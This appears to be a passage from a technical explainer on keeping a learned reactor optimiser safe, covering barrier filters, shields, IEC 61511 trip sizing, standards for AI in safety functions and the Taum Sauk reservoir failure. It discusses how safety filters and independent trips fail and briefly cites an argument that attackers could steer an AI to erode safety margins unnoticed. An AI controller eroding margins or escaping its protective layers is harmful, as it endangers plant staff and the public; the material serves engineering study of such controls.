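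If a faulty optimiser keeps commanding a closed valve, the filter with *q* = 3 lets the reactor warm from 185 °C to 191.3 °C in five minutes and 193.6 °C in ten. The margin shrinks by the same proportion every five minutes, so the temperature approaches 195 °C but never reaches it.

### When the heat estimate is wrong

This guarantee depends on the value of *q*. Suppose the filter assumes 3 °C a minute, but a more active batch of catalyst has raised the true figure to 4. With the filter's minimum cooling, the temperature changes at the rate

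dT/dt = 4 − (3 − 0.2(195 − T)) = 1 + 0.2(195 − T)

This is zero at 200 °C, so the filter holds the reactor at its trip point. The temperature rises from 185 °C to 195 °C in five and a half minutes, and the plant will then trip on any small fluctuation.

The excess equals the error in the heating rate divided by *a*, or 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 °C. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) proves a general bound of the same form for the error that comes from calculating in steps instead of continuously.

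Using the worst-case heating rate of 4 °C a minute fixes the filter. At 195 °C it then requires 67% cooling, enough to hold the temperature even at that rate. However, it cools too much the rest of the time. At the normal heating rate of 3 °C a minute, 50% cooling holds the temperature steady, and the filter already requires that much at 190 °C. The optimiser therefore cannot run the reactor steadily above 190 °C. This limit may matter little here, because 190 °C is also the highest target at which the reactor would usually survive a pump failure without a trip.

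Better measurement would recover some of the lost range. If the plant could estimate the current heating rate to within 0.3 °C a minute from the flow and temperature of the cooling water, the highest steady temperature would rise to 193.5 °C. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control machines, lists justified bounds on such estimates among a filter's requirements, along with fresh data, a correction the equipment can carry out, and a fallback.

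The repaired filter can still fail if something else changes. If deposits in the jacket cut full cooling from 6 °C to 4 °C a minute, the filter would let the temperature settle at 197.5 °C even with normal heating. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) notes that a filter protects the system whatever the policy does, but only under the conditions it was designed for. Outside those conditions, the filter keeps acting but no longer guarantees safety.

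### Delay

A larger *a* reduces the effect of a wrong heating rate but makes the filter act later. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) describes higher values as less restrictive but more short-sighted. Acting later matters on the reactor because the cooling jacket takes 30 seconds to respond. The table assumes that the filter uses *q* = 3 and that the optimiser always commands a closed valve.

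| *a*, per minute | Filter starts to open the valve | Final temperature if true heating is 4 °C a minute, without delay | Peak with a 30-second delay and normal heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 180 °C | 200 °C | Below 195 °C |
| 1 | 192 °C | 196 °C | 195.1 °C |
| 2 | 193.5 °C | 195.5 °C | 195.8 °C |

For this reactor, the temperature stays below the limit if *a* times the delay is less than about 0.37. With *a* = 0.2, the filter tolerates almost two minutes of delay, which leaves room for a slow sensor as well. If *a* is above about 3, the temperature swings around 195 °C indefinitely. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such cycles and unintended resting points in a standard model with no delay.

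The filter must also keep checking between the optimiser's decisions. If the optimiser commands 35% cooling at 185 °C, the repaired filter accepts the command. At the worst-case heating rate, the temperature rises by 1.9 °C a minute and would reach the trip temperature in about eight minutes. If the filter repeats its check every ten seconds, it starts to open the valve within half a minute. *Physical AI* describes this arrangement, in which a slow policy proposes commands and a faster layer checks them.

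### Shields

A barrier filter works with continuous quantities such as temperature, while a discrete shield divides the plant's possible conditions into a finite number of states and calculates the risk of each action in each state beforehand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines that risk as the probability of eventually breaking the limit if the controller takes the action now and the safest available actions afterwards. The shield allows an action if its risk is no higher than a chosen threshold.

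Suppose the reactor is at 193 °C and the optimiser chooses one of five valve positions every minute. Heating normally adds 3 °C a minute, but has a 5% chance of adding 4 °C. With the valve closed, the temperature will certainly pass 195 °C. A quarter-open valve usually leads to 194.5 °C, from which full cooling can recover, but leads to 195.5 °C if the heating is high, so its risk is 5%. The three positions that are at least half open carry no risk, so a shield with a 1% threshold allows only those.

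A pre-shield gives the optimiser a list of allowed actions before it chooses, and a post-shield replaces an unsafe choice afterwards. If every action exceeds the risk threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield allows only the least risky. The threshold applies to each decision separately, and small risks add up over many decisions, so for a hard limit the threshold should be zero or close to it.

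The shield also needs a model of everything that affects safety, and the number of states grows quickly with each added measurement. With 50 bands of temperature and 20 each of feed rate and water temperature, the table has 20,000 states. Two more measurements with 20 bands each would bring it to eight million. Shields therefore work better for decisions with few options, such as which pumps to run.

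### Filters that keep an escape route

A predictive filter simulates a proposed command before allowing it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents one that simulates the command followed by a series of actions from a fallback policy. It passes the command only if the simulated system reaches a state known to be safe. For the simulated car in the paper's tests, that meant being able to stop.

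The reactor's escape route is full cooling, which lowers the temperature by 2 °C a minute even at the worst-case heating rate. If the filter checks every ten seconds and the jacket needs 30 seconds to respond, a bad command can affect the temperature for 40 seconds. With the valve closed, the reactor could gain 2.7 °C in that time, so the filter can allow a closed valve up to 192.3 °C. With the valve half open, it could gain only 0.7 °C, so the optimiser can run steadily at up to 194.3 °C. The repaired barrier filter with *a* = 0.2 stopped the optimiser at 190 °C.

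That extra freedom depends on the cooling working. If the cooling pump fails at 194 °C, the filter can no longer ensure that the reactor stays below 195 °C. Closing the feed doesn't require cooling water, but the reactor can heat up by another 12 °C afterward, so the filter would have to close the feed by 183 °C. This would reduce output too much, so the trip at 200 °C handles pump failures instead.

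A filter can also hand over completely to a trusted controller. The filter in Goodall (2026), *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, switches to a simple backup controller whenever the system might not be able to return to a safe region within a set number of steps. Engineers then have to verify only the backup controller and the prediction, not the neural network. The method learns its model of the system from data and estimates the uncertainty, so its safety guarantee is probabilistic.

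The permitted risks at each step must add up to the total for the whole period. A 1% chance of a violation over a year, divided evenly among one-minute steps, is about one in 53 million per step, which is too small for most plants to check against their data.

Switching can reduce performance, and filters that wait until the last moment can make the system oscillate at the edge of the safe region. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) addresses both problems by simulating different safe actions several steps ahead to find the best replacement. In the paper's small grid-based test environments, looking only a few steps ahead could be enough to find the best path. A filter for a reactor with long delays would probably need to look further ahead.

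### No safe command, or a false measurement

Sometimes no command can keep the system within its limit, so a filter that searches for the nearest safe command finds none. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a filter to choose the least harmful action in such cases. When someone pushed their humanoid robot too hard for it to stay upright, it fell away from the protected area. The filter is a neural network that only approximates the ideal one, so the method has no formal guarantee.

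Learned filters can also become unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) recommends that the system then halt and ask a person for help. A robot arm can often simply stop, but a reactor keeps producing heat after its controller stops, so halting it has to mean closing the feed.

False measurements are harder to handle because the filter may not detect them. If the reactor's sensor might read 2 °C low, engineers can add 2 °C to every reading before the filter uses it, but then the repaired barrier filter stops the optimiser at a displayed 188 °C instead of 190 °C.

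Allowing for larger errors may not make a filter more effective. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) tested a filter on policies that keep small drones apart when their satellite positioning is degraded. The filter made no statistically detectable difference to the number of near collisions, however large an error it allowed for, even though it overrode up to 100% of the policy's actions at the largest allowance. A safe action was nearly always available, so the filter seems to have either failed to act or disrupted a policy that was already working adequately.

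### Google's data-centre cooling system

The best-known industrial use of these checks is Google and DeepMind's data-centre cooling system, described in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). Google had used an AI since 2016 to recommend cooling settings to operators, who found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out. The new version controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions, and sent the best one back to the data centre.

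Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Before any command took effect, the system discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked the chosen action twice. The AI, which ran in the cloud, checked it against limits set by the operators, and the data centre's own control system then checked it against a separate set. The second check is more valuable because a fault in the cloud software would not disable it.

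The cloud software also stayed in constant communication with the data centre, and the system continuously monitored for violations of the limits. If it detected one, it automatically switched to a neutral state, using a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. Ordinary rule-based control was available as a backup, and operators could override the AI at any time.

Google also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some possible savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) confirmed that the algorithm ran independently at several data centres, with a person able to intervene. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the system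 broke a limit or switched to the fallback, so it is hard to judge how much each mechanism contributed.

The system's present state is unclear. Data Centre Magazine (2026) described it in the present tense in January but cited Google's 2016 figure of a 40% cut in cooling energy. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), published in August, still calls that result the industry's best-known benchmark and warns that savings from different sites are not always comparable. Google does not seem to have published a newer account of the safeguards.

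Other companies now use learned controllers in live data centres. The US company Phaidra (2026) reports that its agent cut temperature overshoots during sudden rises in computing load by 75–80% compared with well-tuned PID control. The agent uses the servers' power consumption to predict the heat before the coolant warms up. Phaidra also says that operators can then safely run the cooling water warmer, which saves energy but uses up some of the added margin.

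### Training with the filter in place

Engineers can add a filter after training or train the optimiser with the filter running. Adding it later is simpler, but the filter's corrections can push the plant into states the optimiser never experienced in training. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes this problem in robots, whose policies then choose unreliable actions and fail at their tasks. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) also reports that separating the filter from the controller often degrades performance and robustness. It uses a small drone to test ways of including the filter in training.

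Oh and colleagues prove that a learning program trained behind the filter can do as well as the best policy that never breaks the limit, provided that the filter changes only unsafe actions and stays in place after training, and that the system does not change over time. They tested this on two simulated driving tasks. With the predictive filter, the car never broke the limit during training and scored at least as well as with two standard methods. A filter based on a neural network's estimate of safety allowed some violations, though fewer than the standard methods did.

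The reactor does not fully meet these conditions. The repaired barrier filter blocks safe temperatures between 190 °C and 195 °C, so the optimiser could not learn to use them. Deposits in the jacket also change the system over time.

A policy trained behind a filter may also come to depend on it. Yang and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The policy trained behind a filter succeeded in 98.8% of tests with the filter on but only 38.7% with it off, while a policy trained with no safety measures succeeded in 51.4%. Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, saw the same effect on a real four-wheeled robot, which drove through the obstacle when the filter was off.

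This happens because the filter hides the consequences of bad commands. At 195 °C, it turns commands of 0%, 20% and 40% cooling into the same 50%, so all three get the same score and the optimiser isn't steered towards 40%. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. It can also reduce performance, because the scores don't show which way to improve. A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, so that 40% scores better than 0%.

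Yang and colleagues added a penalty of this kind, and the policy then succeeded in 99.0% of tests with the filter and 92.7% without it. In Guerrier and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained with a penalty but no filter failed to learn the task. Gradually fading out the filter during training worked well, and the final policy avoided the obstacle without it. This method is suitable only in a simulator, because the policy has to make some mistakes that the filter no longer corrects.

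If the reactor's optimiser depended on the filter, errors in the filter's model would be more serious. An optimiser that had learned to command a closed valve and let the filter choose the cooling would keep the reactor constantly at the filter's limit. If the heating rate then rose from the assumed 3 °C a minute to 4 °C, the reactor would drift to 200 °C. An optimiser that held 190 °C on its own would respond to the rising temperature before the filter had to act.

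It seems safest to train the policy with both the filter and a penalty, test it in the simulator with the filter off, and keep the filter on in the plant. Engineers should also track how often the filter intervenes, because a rising count may mean that the optimiser or the plant has changed.

### Why a filter is not an independent layer

A filter protects well against a bad command, but many faults affect both the filter and the optimiser. If both use the same temperature sensor, both will act on a falsely low reading. If they run on the same computer, one crash stops both, along with any watchdog on that computer. If they share a network, a failure can cut off the filter's measurements just as the optimiser's last command becomes dangerous. They may also share a mistake, for example if the same engineer gave both programs an incorrect heating rate of 3 °C a minute.

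Running the filter on the plant's own control hardware, with its own sensor and a model that a different engineer has checked, would help separate it from the controller. However, it would still act through the same cooling valve and depend on the same water supply, so it could not handle a pump failure.

The shared parts limit what even a perfect filter can achieve. Suppose that without a filter the optimiser would push the reactor to its trip 12 times a year, and that one in 20 of those events comes from a fault in a shared sensor. A perfect filter would prevent the others, but the trip would still act 0.6 times a year, or about once every 20 months. The filter makes trips much rarer, but the formal rules on independence determine whether the plant can count it as a separate layer of protection.

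## Sizing the independent trip

The reactor's trip closes the feed at 200 °C, but it can fail. The sensor may stick or the valve may jam open, and nobody may notice until the reactor overheats. Engineers therefore decide in advance how unlikely such a failure has to be, and choose the equipment and testing schedule to match. The required reliability depends on how often the plant needs the trip, which an optimiser can change without modifying the trip.

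### The chance that a trip fails

The trip's logic can detect a broken sensor wire and close the feed at once. The dangerous faults are the ones that stay hidden. A feed valve that has seized open looks just like a working one until a test or a real emergency, because the trip never moves the valve in normal running.

Suppose the reactor's trip develops two undetected dangerous faults per million hours, or 0.0175 a year, and technicians test it once a year and repair what they find. Just after a test, the trip almost certainly works. The chance that it is broken then grows steadily to 1.75% by the end of the year, so the average is half of that:

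PFD = λT/2 = 0.0175 × 1 / 2 = 0.0088

PFD is the probability of failure on demand, λ is the yearly rate of undetected dangerous faults, and T is the time between tests in years. This trip fails about once in 114 demands, so its risk reduction factor is about 114.

IEC 61511, the international standard for trips in the process industry, sorts them into four safety integrity levels (SILs). It measures a trip in one of two ways, depending on how often the plant needs it.

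| Level | Up to one demand a year: probability of failure on demand | More than one demand a year: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The reactor's trip, at 0.0088, is just inside the range for SIL 2, but to qualify it must also meet the standard's requirements for spare equipment, software and procedures. The level applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve, so a sensor rated for SIL 2 does not make a SIL 2 trip. SIL 4 is mostly theoretical in this industry. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) notes that the current edition dropped its special requirements for SIL 4, probably because such trips are too difficult to achieve and maintain.

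### Layer-of-protection analysis

Layer-of-protection analysis is a common way to find out which level a trip needs. A team follows one possible accident from its cause to the harm:

1. It estimates how often the cause occurs.
2. It lists the protections that could each stop the accident alone, and estimates how often each one fails.
3. It multiplies these numbers to find how often the harm would occur.
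4. It compares the result with the frequency that the company tolerates, and the gap shows how reliable the trip must be.

Suppose the reactor's control system fails and shuts off the cooling once in ten years, and the relief valve fails once in 100 demands. The operator's alarm gets no credit because the operator would have less than two minutes to respond. Without a trip, harm would occur 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or 1,000 times per million years. If the company tolerates 10 times per million years, the trip may fail at most once in 100 demands. The actual trip has a 0.0088 probability of failing on demand. With it, harm would occur 0.1 × 0.0088 × 0.01 times a year, or 8.8 times per million years, which meets the target.

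The target is partly a choice. According to Kenexis, a US safety consultancy, some countries set numerical limits on the risk to people outside the plant, while the United States leaves the decision to companies.

Multiplying is also valid only if the layers fail independently. If the same deposits could plug the relief valve and coat the trip's sensor, the true figure would be higher than 8.8.

### What an optimiser does to the sum

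Suppose a learned optimiser takes over, and its mistakes would take the reactor to 220 °C once a year if nothing intervened. Harm would then occur 1 × 0.0088 × 0.01 = 0.000088 times per year, or 88 times per million years. That is almost nine times the target, even though the trip and its test records have not changed.

Not every shutdown counts as a demand. If the water fails at 193 °C and the standby pump restores it two minutes later, the trip acts first, but the temperature would have peaked at about 201 °C even without the trip. The plant loses production, but the shutdown does not add to the 88. Telling the two kinds apart takes an investigation after each shutdown, and a plant that skips it should count every shutdown as a demand.

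The demand rate should therefore be checked once the plant is running. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008), a reprint of IEC's 2003 guidance on the standard, recommends reviewing it periodically and adjusting the safety integrity level if demands are more frequent than expected. Two demands in the first year would be strong evidence against an estimate of one in ten years, because the chance of two or more at that rate is about 0.5%.

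### When demands come every month

Without a safety filter, the previous section's example optimiser pushed the reactor to its trip 12 times a year. The simple product then gives 12 × 0.0088 = 0.105 failed trips a year. That is too high, because the trip develops only 0.0175 dangerous faults a year and each fault can spoil only one demand. When the trip fails to act, the relief valve opens or the vessel fails, and either event reveals the fault.

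A better formula follows the fault instead of the demand. Suppose a fault appears when a fraction *s* of the year remains before the next test. It causes a failed trip only if at least one demand arrives in that time. If demands arrive at random, *D* times a year on average, the probability of this is

1 − e^(−Ds)

The fault is equally likely to appear at any time of year, so *s* is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. Averaging over those values gives

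∫₀¹ (1 − e^(−Ds)) ds = 1 − (1 − e^(−D))/D

Multiplying by the yearly number of faults gives the rate of failed trips:

failed trips a year = λ[1 − (1 − e^(−D))/D]

When *D* is small, the bracket is close to *D*/2 and the formula reduces to the simple product. As *D* grows, the bracket approaches 1, and almost every fault leads to a failed trip. With monthly demands, the result is 0.0175 × 0.917, or about 0.016 a year, close to the trip's own failure rate. The table multiplies each result by the relief valve's 1 in 100.

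| Demands a year | Harm per million years, simple product | Harm per million years, full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 88 | 64 |
| 12 | 1,050 | 161 |
| 52 | 4,560 | 172 |

Multiplying the demand rate by the trip's probability of failure on demand gives a hazard rate that is already somewhat too high at one demand a year and badly wrong above that. The standard therefore changes its measure at one demand a year, and above that rate it uses how often the trip breaks.

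The reactor's trip reaches only SIL 1 on the second measure, because its dangerous failure rate is two per million hours, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. An optimiser that raises the demand rate from once in ten years to once a month therefore reduces the trip from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

Using the wrong measure can also lead engineers to require too much of the trip. With monthly demands, the simple product implies that reaching the target takes a risk reduction factor of 12,000, which is SIL 4. Kenexis points out that the current edition singles out cases that need a factor of 10,000 or more, and the standard calls for reconsidering the design in such cases. The full formula gives a more realistic but still demanding requirement of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which is SIL 2 on the second measure and 16 times better than the present trip.

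### Closing the gap

More frequent tests help if demands are fairly rare. The same formula applies, with *D* as the number of demands between tests. With one demand a year, monthly tests would cut the harm from 64 to about 7 per million years, which meets the target. With monthly demands, even weekly tests would leave it at about 19. Each full test also closes the feed valve, so weekly tests would interrupt production 52 times a year.

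Another remedy is a second trip with its own sensor, logic and valve. If the two failed independently, both would be broken at the same moment only about one time in 10,000. In practice, some faults affect both, and if one fault in ten does, the pair fails about once in 1,040 demands. At one demand a year, that gives 9.6 per million years, only just inside the target. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared faults.

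The guidance that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted makes the same point with two identical systems, each with a risk reduction factor of about 3,300. Multiplying the two factors would suggest a combined factor of over 10 million, but the systems share a technology, a specification and the people who program and maintain them. According to the guidance, it is better to pair the first system with a simple one built from different parts, such as a single switch and a relay.

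The plant can also reduce the number of demands. The previous section's perfect filter, with its 0.6 demands a year, would reduce the harm from 161 to about 43 per million years. Adding the second trip would reduce it to about 6. Running the reactor at a lower temperature would also help.

### The rules on the control system

IEC 61511 limits how much of this a plant may claim. The second edition (2016), with its 2017 amendment, is in force, and IEC (2026) still listed that version in the set it published in February. The standard's rules on the control system predate learned optimisers, but most apply without difficulty.

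The first rule, clause 8.2.2, covers accidents caused by the control system. A plant may not assume that its control system has a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years. Most companies round this to one in ten years, the figure in the reactor example. Ed Marszal, president of Kenexis and a member of the US committee for the standard, considers this rate pessimistic for the hardware, since a plant with 100 control loops would have ten dangerous failures a year. However, the rate also allows for human mistakes, such as an operator leaving a loop in manual. A company that claims a lower rate is claiming SIL 1 performance, and has to design, test and manage the controller as a safety system.

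For a learned controller, one dangerous failure in ten years is better treated as the best case, because that figure describes ordinary control loops and no comparable record exists for learned policies. If a new policy runs for two years without a dangerous failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 a year, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate of one in ten years would take 30 years without a failure, although several plants running the same policy could pool their experience. Retraining the policy arguably restarts the count. It therefore seems prudent to size the trip for at least one demand a year until the plant has evidence of a lower rate.

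Under clause 9.3.2, a plant may claim a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for a protective function in the control system, unless it builds and manages that function to the full standard. Kenexis gives the example of a furnace that heats a liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst, so the control system turns the burner down to a small flame. This protects the tubes without a lengthy restart, and the trip that cuts off the fuel remains as a backup.

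The reactor could have a similar function that cuts the feed to a trickle at 196 °C, through a valve that neither the optimiser nor the trip uses. Assuming the same response time and leftover heat as for the trip, the temperature would peak at about 208 °C even if the trip failed. At one demand a year, a factor of 10 for this function reduces the frequency of harm from 88 to 8.8 per million years. The plant has to document and test the function to claim that factor.

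Under clause 9.3.4, only two items in one accident scenario may depend on the control system. If the control system causes the accident, the plant may claim one protective layer in that system. Otherwise, it may claim two. On the furnace, the failed flow loop, the alarm for hot tubes and the turned-down burner all depend on the control system, so the plant can't claim both the alarm and the burner as protection. An optimiser usually sends its commands through the control system, even if it runs on a separate server, so engineers should count its mistakes as control system failures. The plant may then claim only one of the alarm, the filter and the feed cutback, however well all three work.

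A mechanical pump failure is different, because the cause is outside the control system and two layers can count. But if a second optimiser sets the pump's speed, a pump that runs too slowly becomes a control system failure, and only one of those layers still counts. Giving an optimiser control of more equipment can therefore weaken the safety case even if the optimiser never makes a mistake.

Clause 9.3.5 requires each claimed layer to be separate enough from the cause and the other layers for the claim to hold. Marszal's rule of thumb is that sensors, input cards, output cards and valves should be separate, with only the central processor in common. His detailed calculations show that two items that share only a processor can reach a combined factor of 100 but not 1,000. A backup controller that takes over when the first one fails doesn't count as independent, because the two share parts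 and the backup never takes over if the fault goes undetected.

Under this rule, the plant should claim no risk reduction for the safety filter if the filter reads the optimiser's temperature sensor and moves the optimiser's cooling valve, even though it prevents 19 out of 20 demands. If the filter had its own sensor and valve, the plant could claim a factor of only 10. A second server running the same learned policy gives no independence either, because identical policies make the same mistake from the same readings.

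The trip itself has to meet the strictest requirement. Under clause 9.4, engineers check that no single fault is likely to disable several layers, and the guidance on clause 11 lists the parts that plants normally keep separate: sensors, valves, logic and wiring. Suppose the trip shared the optimiser's sensor, and that sensor failed by reading far too low once per million hours, or 0.0088 times a year. Each failure would both make the optimiser shut off the cooling and keep the trip from acting, leaving only the relief valve. This fault alone would cause harm 88 times per million years, as often as one extra ordinary demand a year would.

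The optimiser may still use the trip's measurements. The guidance suggests copying the signal from the trip's sensor to the control system through an isolator, which stops faults from passing back to the trip. The control system can then compare this signal with its own sensor's to detect drift. If the trip has three sensors, the control system can use the middle reading, so that one faulty sensor no longer causes a demand on the trip. The connection should carry data only from the trip to the control system, so that the optimiser can't change the trip.

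The second edition also requires a procedure to identify changes that affect the trip, such as a redesign of the control system. Installing an optimiser is such a change. Raising the optimiser's target temperature, retraining it or giving it control of another valve can be too, since each can alter the number of demands on the trip.

### Can a learned model be the trip?

So far the optimiser has been the thing that the trip guards against. A plant could also use a learned model inside the trip itself. The standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on the subject in January 2024, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469. It covers three uses of AI:

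- AI inside a safety function, such as a neural network that decides when to close the reactor's feed.
- Ordinary safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, such as the 200 °C trip.
- AI that helps people design safety functions, for example by writing the trip's software.

The report also grades uses of AI by their effect on safety. In ISO/IEC's final draft (2023), level A is AI inside the safety system, level B is AI used only to develop it, and level D is AI separated enough from the safety system that it cannot affect it. Level C is AI outside the safety function that affects it indirectly, for example by raising or lowering the demand rate. The reactor's optimiser is at level C even if it has no connection to the trip.

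A second scale classifies the AI technology. Class I covers AI, such as a simple model with a known physical basis, that engineers can develop and check under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody has yet identified adequate methods for class III. A large neural network that nobody can explain is likely to be in class II or III.

TR 5469 sets no requirements. The British standards body BSI says that existing general safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. A planned specification, TS 22440, is meant to fill this gap. ISO/IEC deleted the original project in May 2024, and the work has continued in several parts. Part 1 will contain the requirements, for use alongside existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Part 3, which contains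 examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

IEC 61508, the general safety standard behind IEC 61511, is also changing. Voting on the first part of its third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC's listing for *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) still shows it as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft scope of Part 1, on BSI's page for the standard, covers class I software, and class II software that also meets TS 22440. The BSI page for Part 3, on software, also lists class III, so the drafts were inconsistent on how to treat the hardest cases.

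### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to take part in assessing safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partly "self-evolving" behaviour, and machines with such systems built in. Many makers of conventional safety components can still certify their products on their own if they follow the recognised standards.

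A trip that kept learning in service would clearly fall under these rules if it protected a compressor or another machine. It is less clear whether they cover a model that its maker trains once and then freezes, because the Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A trip that protects a reactor vessel may come under pressure-equipment law instead. Myklebust and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act separately classifies AI safety components as high-risk if they are used to run supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity.

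### The arguments for and against

Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, argues that AI may optimise, advise and coordinate, but that the protection layers must stay outside it. Process safety engineers assume that every operator, controller and sensor will eventually be wrong, so the controller should never be its own last line of defence. Koelemij also argues that an attacker could manipulate an AI into making small, plausible changes that gradually reduce the safety margin while everything appears normal. If the same system were both optimiser and protector, an attacker who took it over could remove both the margin and the trip.

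That argument rules out giving both jobs to one AI. It is less decisive against a separate learned trip with its own sensors and no link to the optimiser. The stronger objection to that design is that training data contain few emergencies. The ISO/IEC draft warns that a learning system can overemphasise common conditions and overlook extreme but critical ones, the only ones in which a trip matters. Continued learning also moves the system away from the version engineers tested.

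Proving the reliability of a learned trip is hard too. An ordinary trip's logic only checks whether the reading is above 200 °C, so engineers can verify it completely and estimate the remaining risk from the failure rates of the parts. A learned model needs statistical evidence as well. To show at 95% confidence that it fails on no more than 0.88% of demands, engineers would need about 340 realistic emergencies without a failure. A plant with one demand in ten years would have to get nearly all of them from a simulator, so the strength of the evidence would depend on how accurately the simulator reproduces real emergencies.

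Learned trips may be useful because some dangers do not show up in any single measurement. A model that monitors temperature, feed and cooling water together might detect a runaway reaction at 190 °C, several minutes before a fixed limit would. The draft report cites new methods of reducing risk as the reason for considering AI in safety functions.

Myklebust and colleagues expect AI to become part of a trip only in rare cases, and they list extra work that existing safety standards don't cover, including analysing the hazards the AI itself introduces, preparing the data, and monitoring the model for drift. They describe an architecture, adapted from TR 5469, in which fixed logic restricts the model's output and a supervisor can switch to a simple backup. A proposed extension adds a separate monitoring program and makes the supervisor a person. That could work for decisions that take weeks,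 such as whether to retrain the model, but not for an emergency on the reactor, when the person would have less than two minutes.

On the reactor, the natural backup is a simple check against 200 °C, which the existing trip already performs. It therefore makes more sense to keep that trip and add a learned detector that can close the feed earlier but cannot keep it open. If the detector failed, the plant would be no worse protected than before, as long as nobody had relaxed the trip or its tests because of the detector.

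Even a low rate of false alarms could shut the plant down often. A detector that decides once a minute makes 525,600 decisions a year. If one in 10,000 were a false alarm and the errors were independent, it would stop the plant about 53 times a year. Keeping false shutdowns to one a year would require an error rate below two in a million. Restarts carry risks of their own, so a detector with a higher error rate could do more harm than good and would be better used to warn the operators.

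## How independent protection is lost

The reactor's trip has a calculated failure rate of about once in 114 demands, assuming that its sensor is where the drawings show it, technicians test the whole trip every year, and nobody has switched it off. Accident investigators have often found such assumptions to be false. The best-documented cases predate learned optimisers, but an optimiser would depend on the same kinds of sensors, switches and bypass rules.

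### Taum Sauk

The Taum Sauk plant in Missouri stores electricity by pumping water up to a mountaintop reservoir at night and letting it run back down through turbines by day. Software stopped the pumps when the reservoir was full, and nobody was on site at night to check. On 14 December 2005 the pumps kept running after the reservoir was full. Water poured over the wall for about 20 minutes and washed out the rock underneath. The wall gave way at about 5:15 am, and the reservoir emptied within 25 minutes. The flood destroyed the home of a state park superintendent, but nobody died.

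According to the *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) by FERC, the US federal energy regulator, AmerenUE lined its reservoir in late 2004 to stop leaks and replaced the level instruments. The wall had sunk unevenly since construction, by 30 to 60 cm, so its lowest point set the real limit. The pumps used to stop with the water at least 60 cm below that point. But the painted gauge that staff used had sunk about 30 cm with the wall. When AmerenUE installed an accurate gauge and kept the same target number, the real water level rose by 30 cm, which removed half the margin.

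The company also routinely pumped the reservoir as high as possible because every foot of water meant profitable electricity, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse*. The plant's superintendent told state investigators that he felt pressure from his bosses after he lowered the level slightly in October 2005. By FERC's figures, the top foot held only about 1.3% of the reservoir's water.

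Three pressure sensors near the bottom measured the level from the weight of the water above them. All three sat in the same plastic pipe on the dam's sloping inner face. When the fastenings failed, the pipe bowed sideways and pulled the sensors up the slope. With less water above them, their readings were too low.

In late September, AmerenUE noticed a sensor error of about 12 cm and corrected for it in the software. A week later, staff saw that the pipes had bowed. They lowered the water level at which the last pump would stop to 91 cm below the lowest point of the wall and planned the repair for the following spring. This margin covered any sensor error under 91 cm, but the pipes kept moving, and by 14 December the error was about 1.2 m. When the water was 22 cm above the lowest point of the wall, the display showed it a metre below that point, 9 cm too low to stop the pump.

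### Probes above the wall

The backup was a pair of probes, separate from the pressure sensors, that would stop the pumps if the probes got wet. AmerenUE originally installed them below the top of the wall, but they did not remain below it.

| | Lower probe | Upper probe |
|---|---|---|
| As first installed, November 2004 | 30 cm below the wall's lowest point | 24 cm below |
| On the drawing of December 2004 | 9 cm below | 3 cm below |
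| As found on 30 September 2005, and at the breach | 12 cm above | 20 cm above |

At their final heights, the probes could not touch still water until it was already spilling over the wall.

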